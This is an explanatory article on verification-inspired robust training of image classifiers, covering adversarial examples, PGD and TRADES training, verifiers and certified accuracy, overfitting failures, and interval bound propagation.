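# Verification-inspired robust training of neural networks, and why it does not prove robustness

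## What does it mean for a neural network to be provably robust?

Verification-inspired robust training is a family of methods for making neural networks resist small, malicious changes to their inputs. The methods borrow from formal verification, which proves mathematically what a program can and cannot do. Some add a term to the loss that training minimises, and others add examples to the training data. Such training usually makes a network harder to fool and easier to verify, but it does not prove that the network is robust. That requires running a verifier (a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region) on the trained network, and any proof covers only the regions that the verifier checked.

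### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its answer. The classifier computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by constants (the weights), adds further constants, and passes the results through an activation function, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) builds its account of the subject from these components. The ReLU consists of two straight lines joined at zero, which makes exact verification possible but computationally demanding.

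Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the network gives the correct class y a lower probability on input x. For each of many batches of examples, training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. This procedure does not restrict what the network does at points that are close to the training examples but not among them.

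That gap has consequences. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image classifier, GoogLeNet, and computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. They then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raised the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

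The change was invisible at ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reports that the network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer.

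Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If every pixel shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. This total grows with n even though each pixel changes by only ε. With n = 100,000, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum shifts by 7, which can easily change the network's answer.

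### Why trying examples cannot settle the matter

Local robustness is the property that rules such cases out around one input. Fix an input x with correct class y and a radius ε. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs x′ in which no coordinate differs from that of x by more than ε. The network f is locally robust at x if

$$\forall x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y$$

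The property holds if the network outputs class y for every x′ within ε of x. It is local because it covers only the inputs in this ball around x.

Robustness is hard to prove because the claim must hold for every point in the ball, so testing individual points can refute it but never establish it. Even for a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the ball has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236, in addition to the points in its interior. Random sampling is also a particularly weak way to find counterexamples. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, random noise has on average no effect on a weighted sum because its effects cancel, whereas an adversarial change shifts every term in the same direction.

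*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) measures how misleading tests on random points can be. When tested on random points from the balls, its networks scored 100% on one version of robustness and above 98% on another. The verifier Marabou, run on networks with ordinary training, proved robustness for between 0 and 1.5% of the images, depending on the dataset and the property. These networks had a smaller hidden layer, so the figures are not directly comparable, but layer size alone does not explain such a wide gap. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the requirement covers points that the dataset does not contain, so someone has to build it into the training deliberately.

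### The min-max objective

The standard way to do so comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the examples. They replaced the loss at each example with the worst loss anywhere in its ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

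The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization by finding the point in the ball where the network's loss is highest. The outer minimization is the trainer's task of choosing weights that keep the loss low even at that point. If we could compute the inner maximum exactly and found it close to zero at an input, we would know that no allowed perturbation of that input could fool the network.

It is hard to compute exactly whether a network is robust. *Reluplex* (2017), which presented an early verifier for ReLU networks, argued that the underlying decision problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer and very simple requirements. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplied a bound missing from the earlier argument and extended the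 hardness result to networks with only ReLU activations. The proofs encode 3SAT, a standard logic problem, as a network, so a fast method for deciding reachability would also solve 3SAT quickly. Intuitively, the problem is hard because each ReLU is either off or on, so n of them allow up to 2^n combinations. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier to verify, and verification-inspired training aims partly to produce such networks.

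Training would require computing the inner maximum for every example at every step, so in practice it uses estimates, which can be too high or too low.

An attack estimates the worst loss in the ball from below. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point in the ball and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back to the nearest point in the ball whenever it leaves. The loss at the final point is the adversarial loss. Because that point is in the ball, its loss cannot exceed the worst loss, but it may be much lower. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD, because when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. They also conceded that isolated points with a much larger loss could still exist.

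A verifier estimates from above. It computes sound bounds, limits that the true worst case can never exceed, for instance by carrying a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the layers. The loss computed from those bounds is the verified loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out both estimates, which together enclose the quantity that training is after:

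$$L_{\text{adversarial}} \;\le\; \max_{x'} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; L_{\text{verified}}$$

The worst case can be terrible even when the value on the left is low. A low value on the right does limit the worst case, but only for that ball and those weights, and a high value there may only mean that the bound is loose.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Verifiers usually work with margins instead of the loss. For each wrong class i, the margin at x′ is the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. If the smallest margin over the whole ball is positive, the network is robust there. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes verification as minimising the margins over the ball, or computing a lower bound on the minimum. A positive result is a certificate, a proof that this fixed network is robust throughout this ball.

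Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier stops early with a bound that is quick to compute. If that bound is negative, the verifier can only return "unknown", because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and reasonable running time, in which practical tools give up one. Early verifiers gave up reasonable running time. Many later ones gave up completeness instead, because an occasional "unknown" is merely inconvenient, while a verifier that certifies unsafe networks is useless.

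Branch-and-bound turns quickly computed bounds into a complete method. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) developed it for ReLU networks. The verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, it stops with a proof, and if it finds a point with a negative margin, it stops with a counterexample. Otherwise it picks a ReLU that could be off or on, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds each separately. For example, suppose the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding the terms one at a time gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the answer is "unknown". Splitting the ReLU gives two cases. When x is negative, the ReLU is zero and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is more than 0.5. When x is zero or positive, the ReLU equals x, the two terms cancel, and the margin is exactly 0.5. The margin is positive in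 both cases, which completes the proof. Once the verifier has split every ReLU, each remaining case is linear and a linear program can solve it exactly, but the number of cases can double with every split.

An annual contest tests how far this goes in practice. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that first place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. Because soundness is the priority, tools get 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one claiming a violation has to prove it, since it can produce the offending input and the organisers can run the network on it. Even so, Kaulen and colleagues note that tools often cannot settle hard properties with a reasonable amount of computation.

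### Three accuracies and the one nobody can measure

Researchers summarise a network's performance on a test set with three figures:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the correct class throughout the ball.

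What one would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which the network really is locally robust. For networks of any size it is usually impossible to compute, but the other figures enclose it:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust}$$

If a sound verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class everywhere in the ball around an input, the network is robust at that input. If the network is robust at an input, the ball contains no adversarial example, so the input survives any attack within it. An input that survives an attack may still not be robust, because the attack can miss an adversarial example. A verifier can also run out of time before it certifies a robust input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise describes how attack results can overestimate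 robustness and certified accuracy can underestimate it.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, PGD fails to find an adversarial example for 620 of those, and a verifier certifies 500. The true robust accuracy is then between 50% and 62%. The 120 images that survive PGD but aren't certified are undecided. Some may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, and others may be robust. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound and a better verifier can raise the lower bound, without any change to the network. These bounds hold only if the figures are for the same test inputs and the same perturbation ball.

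### How training and verification came together

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) write in *NLP Verification* that robust training with PGD predates verification, and that contemporary methods often derive from verifiers, through either a regulariser (a penalty added to the main loss to encourage a desired property) or specific forms of data augmentation. The dates only partly support the first claim. Goodfellow and colleagues were training on gradient-based adversarial examples in 2014, but *Reluplex* appeared in February 2017, four months before the PGD paper by Mądry and colleagues, and the survey by Meng and colleagues lists a verifier from 2010. The claim about influence is better supported, since PGD training does not need a verifier, while many later methods adopted the bounds that verifiers compute or the properties they check.

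Training borrows from verification because verification tends to fail on networks whose training ignored it, as Marabou's 0 to 1.5% showed. The 2021 study by Casadio and colleagues therefore describes a continuous verification cycle. A developer trains a network, runs a verifier on it, and looks at where the proof fails. The developer then changes the loss or the data to address the failed property, retrains, and verifies again. Sometimes the network also has to be made smaller. To make Marabou usable, the researchers cut the hidden layer from 100 neurons to 30. Each round of retraining changes the weights, so the old certificate no longer applies and the verifier has to start again from scratch.

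## What does training on perturbed examples achieve?

The min-max objective requires finding the worst point in each perturbation ball. The simplest substitute is data augmentation, in which a developer adds altered copies of the training examples with the same labels and hopes that training on them approximates training on the worst case.

### Random noise and label-preserving changes

A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after a small shift, rotation or change of scale, so the altered copy can keep its label. Training on such copies helps a network classify photographs that vary in ordinary ways. It does little for robustness within the ball, because even a one-pixel shift can change individual pixels by far more than ε, which puts the copy outside the ball.

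Random noise does stay inside the ball, but it almost never comes near the worst case. For the neuron in the earlier example, with n = 100,000 pixels, the worst perturbation shifts the sum by εmn = 7. If every pixel instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the average shift is zero and the standard deviation is

$$\varepsilon m \sqrt{n/3} \approx 0.013$$

The worst-case shift grows in proportion to n, while a typical random shift grows only with the square root of n, so the gap widens as images get larger. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that a random point produces even a tenth of the worst shift is below e^(−n/200), which here is less than one in 10^200. A network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but with odds this small, no realistic number of noisy copies will come close to the worst case.

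Goodfellow and colleagues ran the experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Networks trained on noisy images did about as badly. Their error rate was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel up or down by exactly ε, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

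Augmentation can even reduce robustness. In 2021, Casadio and colleagues added two perturbed copies of each image and found that small networks became easier to attack than networks trained without augmentation, even when a gradient-based attack produced the copies. One plausible reason is that fixed adversarial copies become less adversarial as the weights change. An 18-layer network did gain some robustness from augmentation, though less than from adversarial training or from losses based on logical constraints.

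### FGSM and PGD training

Adversarial training recomputes the perturbed examples for every batch, using the current weights. The cheapest version uses the formula that turned the panda into a gibbon, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as a straight line across the ball. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for a small change δ

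$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i$$

Since no coordinate may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. This gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum through an S-shaped function, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at one point.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the loss at the FGSM point. The network resisted the attack better, and its error on clean digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But it was still badly overconfident when it misclassified an adversarial example, with an average confidence of 81.4% in the wrong answer.

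PGD repeats the FGSM step several times at a smaller size:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the move back into the ball. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. Ten such steps cover 20/255, which is enough to cross the whole ball from one side to the other. Training then goes as follows:

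1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around each image in the batch.
2. Run the PGD steps while holding the weights fixed.
3. Compute the loss at the final points and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Discard the perturbed images and repeat with the next batch.

Step 3 holds the perturbed point fixed, although changing the weights also moves the worst point. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found a unique, exact maximum, because the gradient at that point is then also the gradient of the worst-case loss. PGD may miss that maximum, so in practice training lowers the loss at whatever point the attack finds.

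With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only need to be accurate on clean examples, since the boundary between classes has to bend around whole balls rather than single points. Adversarial training also takes more computation, since ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations per batch, and it often lowers clean accuracy. In the 2021 study by Casadio and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy on traffic signs from 92.4% to 83.5%.

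### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy explicit. It divides a network's robust error into natural error, the share of inputs the network misclassifies without any attack, and boundary error, the share it classifies correctly but for which an adversarial example exists within ε. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the network misclassified 100, and PGD found adversarial examples for another 280. Its natural error was 10% and its boundary error was at least 28%.

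The loss has one term for each kind of error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they match:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the vector of class probabilities the network gives for x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises differences between the network's outputs on x and x_adv, and β sets its weight. PGD finds x_adv by maximising the divergence instead of the ordinary loss. It must start slightly away from x, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x.

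A network that gave the same answer to every image would minimize the second term, so the first term is also needed. The second term does not use the correct label y, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The 2020 paper does this, taking labels for those images from a network with ordinary training. As with PGD training, the penalty covers only the perturbed images that the attack finds.

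### Adding counterexamples to the training set

Counterexample-guided augmentation is a version of the continuous verification cycle in which the developer adds each violation that a search tool finds to the training set, retrains, and searches again. Adversarial training, by contrast, discards its perturbed examples after each batch.

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied this to squeezeDet, a network that detects cars on the road. Their renderer produced scenes from 14 settings, such as the positions of the cars and the brightness, so it could label every scene automatically. They counted a scene as a counterexample if precision (the share of reported cars that were real) or recall (the share of real cars that the network reported) fell below 75%. Adding 750 counterexamples found by random sampling raised precision on new counterexamples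 by an average of 14.4 percentage points. Cropping, flipping and blurring existing images raised it by 4.9 points. The comparison did not include adding 750 ordinary new scenes, so some of the gain may come from having new images. *VERIFAI* (2019) built the same scheme into a general toolkit.

Counterexamples became harder to find with each round. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They described the growing difficulty as "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance", and search time can't support a much stronger claim. After two rounds of retraining, the detector had 99% precision on the original test set, yet the third search still produced hundreds of scenes on which its precision was 53%.

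The search tool determines whether the loop ends with a proof. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) distinguishes a complete verifier from a falsifier, a tool such as PGD that may miss a counterexample. If the loop stops because a verifier finds no counterexample, that last run alone proves that the final network meets the requirement at every point of the input set. The loop can also stop because a falsifier finds no counterexample, but this does not prove that the network meets the requirement.

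Boetius and colleagues repaired an MNIST network by searching for violations with a PGD-style falsifier and calling a verifier only when the falsifier found none. This was much faster than using the verifier throughout. But the verifier often found violations that the falsifier had missed, and the network then needed several more repairs.

The loop may also never stop. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, the requirement is that the output is never negative for x between 0 and 1, and each repair picks the smallest θ that fixes all the counterexamples so far. The smallest θ that meets the requirement is 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, it gives x = 1, and one repair is enough. But a verifier that can return any violation might give x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, continuing towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ only as far as the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches even 1/2.

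Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the verifier returns the worst violation. They also proved that it can run forever when the input set is unbounded. They left open whether it always ends for neural networks with bounded input sets, such as perturbation balls. In their experiments, however, repairing the larger networks was usually faster with verifiers that stopped at the first violation than with verifiers that looked for the worst one.

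Perturbed examples also need correct labels. When a renderer generates an example, the label is already known, and methods that perturb an input within a small ball assume that the original label still applies. Larger changes may alter the correct label, so *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction* (2021) uses a verifier to find a nearby input that changes the network's output, then has a human expert label it before adding it to the training set.

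### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM takes far less computation than training with ten-step PGD because FGSM needs only one extra gradient per batch. But it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate under the one-step attack used in training while its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero.

The failure can occur when the straight-line assumption is wrong. Suppose the loss rises away from x, peaks halfway to the edge of the ball, and then falls back. The slope at x points the right way, but FGSM jumps past the peak to the edge, where the loss is low again. PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak. Training on FGSM points therefore does not teach the network to remove the peak. Consistent with this, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) points to strong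 links between catastrophic overfitting and a loss that is far from linear around the training images.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, or pass through the training data. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% between two consecutive saves, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Before the drop, FGSM and PGD pushed images in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Afterwards the similarity was zero, so the FGSM examples were no longer a useful guide to the perturbations that fooled the network. Measured with a weaker three-step PGD, robust accuracy also misleadingly appeared to rise, to 86%.

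Pan also tested why training does not restore the lost robustness. A running average of the weights stayed robust during the run. Moving gradually from that average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss changes so little, its gradient barely pushes the weights back toward the robust average.

*SORA* (2026) groups remedies for the collapse by strategy, including added randomness and adaptive step sizes. De Palma and colleagues describe two that use randomness. RS-FGSM starts from a random point in the ball and takes a slightly longer step of 1.25ε, which prevents the collapse at moderate radii. N-FGSM starts from a random point in a ball twice as wide and does not move the result back into the original ball. At larger radii, even N-FGSM may need a regulariser that keeps the loss close to linear.

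Recent one-step methods do quite well on AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM training. When the same recipe used an ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed, so a single successful run is poor evidence that a method avoids collapse. Pan reached 50.45% by resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images dropped sharply. Half the runs collapsed without the resets, compared with none of the four that used them. Resetting does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too, and it depends on repeatedly testing the network with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

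### Robust overfitting

A stronger training attack does not prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows this overfitting starting on CIFAR-10 shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, which scales each weight update. Clean accuracy continues to improve on both sets, so a developer who watches only that measure will miss the problem.

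The effect grows with the radius. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared four radii on CIFAR-10 and found that the effect was much weaker at 2/255 than at larger radii. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that a network classified robustly at its peak but not at the end of training. The network still classified them correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as ε increased. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise from the training images, which an attacker can exploit, while keeping the useful features it has learned.

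A shortage of data seems to be part of the cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews literature reporting that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple mathematical models. The easiest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rebuffi and colleagues note that early stopping improved plain PGD training about as much as TRADES had.

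### Extra and synthetic data

Training on more images can remove robust overfitting. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10, with pseudo-labels (labels assigned by a trained network), test accuracy no longer declined.

Rebuffi and colleagues then looked for a way to improve robustness without outside images. Earlier studies had found that elaborate data augmentation did not raise a network's best robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging, which evaluates the network using a running average of its weights from recent training steps. Averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady during training. MixUp, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, both kept robust accuracy from declining, but MixUp also lowered its peak. With averaging, CutMix reached 60.07% robust accuracy at ε =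 8/255, compared with 57.20% for the previous best method without outside data.

Since then, synthetic images have taken results much further. They come from diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, collected the following CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, including their own in the last row:

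| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, plus alignment | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

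WRN networks are convolutional, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer. Only part of the gains in the table comes from the additional images, because network size and training time also change. For example, when the number of images rose from 1 to 20 million on the same WRN-28-10 network, the number of epochs also tripled.

The alignment in the last row is an extra loss term that pulls the classifier's internal activations towards those of the diffusion model, and it gave modest but consistent gains. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a ConvNeXt-B network reached 49.40% AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 4/255 without synthetic images, 54.34% with 4 million of them, and 56.42% when alignment was added.

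It is not obvious why synthetic images help so much. For CIFAR-10, the generator learns only from the original training set, so its images contain no new information about the world. Researchers have mostly credited better image quality, but Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main factor. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

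## How does a verifier's bound become a training loss?

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explain how minimising the adversarial loss can mislead training. This loss is too low wherever the attack performs badly, so the optimiser may settle on weights that merely defeat the attack. An upper bound is too high wherever it is loose, so the optimiser tends to move away from weights that make it loose. Certified training therefore minimises an upper bound, called the verified loss.

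### From margins to a loss

Write mᵢ(x′) for the margin of the correct class y over a wrong class i at x′. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends on the scores only through these margins:

$$L(\theta, x', y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i(x')}\Big)$$

For each wrong class, an incomplete verifier computes a number m̲ᵢ that the margin never falls below anywhere in the ball. Putting those numbers into the same formula gives the verified loss:

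$$L_{\text{verified}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)$$

The verified loss is at least the worst-case loss. At any point x′ in the ball, each true margin is at least m̲ᵢ, so each term of the first sum is at most the matching term of the second. Adding the terms and taking the logarithm preserves the order, so the loss at x′ cannot exceed the verified loss. This holds for every x′ in the ball, including the worst one. The same argument works for any loss that depends only on the margins and never falls when a margin shrinks. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) credits the result to Wong and Kolter, whose method appears below.

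The verified loss can exceed the worst-case loss even when every m̲ᵢ is exact, because the margins against different classes may be smallest at different points of the ball, while an attacker has to choose a single point. In practice, most of the gap comes from loose bounds.

If the verified loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every m̲ᵢ is positive, so the current network is robust throughout that ball. With only two classes, a loss of ln 2 or more means that the verifier has failed to certify the input.

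### Interval bound propagation

The verified loss requires a verifier fast enough to run on every example at every training step. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is about the simplest. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues) builds on earlier interval methods and shows how to train large networks with them.

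It is convenient to describe an interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. At the input, the centres are the pixel values and every radius is ε. A layer with weights W and added constants b changes them as follows:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = W\mu + b, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. A weight of −3 flips an interval and stretches it threefold, so the sign of a weight doesn't affect the radius. The limits are then the centre plus or minus the radius. The ReLU never falls when its input rises, so its output limits are the ReLU of its input limits.

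Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). There are two classes, and the margin is h₁ − h₂. The input is (1, 0.3) and ε is 0.2.

1. The first input lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.3 and radius 0.4, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.7. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.7 and radius 0.4, so it lies between 0.3 and 1.1.
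3. All these limits are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The margin has centre 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and radius 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so IBP places it between −0.2 and 1.4.

The true minimum is easy to find here. Both ReLUs are on throughout the ball, so the margin equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never below 0.2. The network is robust at this input, but IBP's lower limit is negative and the verifier has to answer "unknown". The losses differ accordingly:

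| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| True worst case | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| IBP bound | −0.2 | 0.80 |

IBP reaches −0.2 by subtracting the largest h₂, 1.1, from the smallest h₁, 0.9. No single input produces both values, because h₁ is 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.2. IBP combines them anyway because it keeps a separate interval for each neuron and doesn't track that both neurons depend on x₁.

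Gowal and colleagues remove some of this error in the last layer. Suppose the correct class has score h + 1 and the wrong class has score h, where h lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h and gives a margin of exactly 1. Their method therefore merges the last layer with the subtraction and bounds the margins directly, as step 4 does. This gave a small but consistent improvement.

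The rules use only multiplication, addition and ReLUs, so backpropagation can compute how each weight affects the bounds, and gradient descent can adjust the weights as usual. The bounds are also fast to compute. On a small MNIST network, ordinary training took 1.5 seconds per epoch, IBP took 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds. A faster version of Wong and Kolter's method took 2 minutes.

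### Tighter certificates

The first certificates that researchers trained with were more elaborate. Raghunathan and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and bounded how steeply the margin can change. If no coordinate moves by more than ε, then

$$m(x') \ge m(x) - \varepsilon \max_{z} \lVert \nabla m(z) \rVert_1$$

where z ranges over the ball and the norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. FGSM uses the gradient at x alone, whereas this bound uses the largest gradient anywhere in the ball, which is why it is sound.

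Finding that largest gradient is hard. Raghunathan and colleagues first let the slope of each ReLU take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the input, which can only increase the maximum. This leaves a problem that resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing linked points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. They replaced the remaining problem with a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that standard software can solve. In the worked example, the largest gradient norm is 2, which would give the exact bound of 0.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2. The semidefinite program gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, instead of 2, which lowers the bound to 0.12. The bound is still positive, so this method certifies the input where IBP fails.

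The result of the semidefinite program depends only on the weights, so one calculation for each pair of classes covers every input. Training adds this result to the loss as a regulariser. Solving the program at every step would be too slow, so the method uses its dual, a companion minimisation problem in which any choice of variables gives a valid bound. Training adjusts those variables along with the weights, and the part of each step that takes the most computation is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the trained network had 4.2% clean error and a certificate that no attack could raise the error above 35%. For networks trained in other ways, the bounds were too high to be meaningful.

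Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, developed a certificate for deeper ReLU networks. The difficulty lies in unstable ReLUs, those whose input can be negative or positive within the ball. If the input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the possible pairs of v and output h lie on a bent line. The convex approach replaces the bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

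$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}$$

Replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle turns minimising the margin into a linear program. The triangles contain every input-output pair the real ReLUs can produce, so the program's minimum is never above the true minimum margin. If no ReLU is unstable over the ball, as in the worked example, nothing is relaxed and the bound is exact.

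Solving such a program for every neuron is still too slow for training. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which it took 34 to 1,523 times as long as a simpler relaxation that places each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by using the dual problem and setting its variables with a formula, which gives the same bounds as the parallel lines. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they certified an error of at most 5.82%, far below 35%, although they also used a deeper network.

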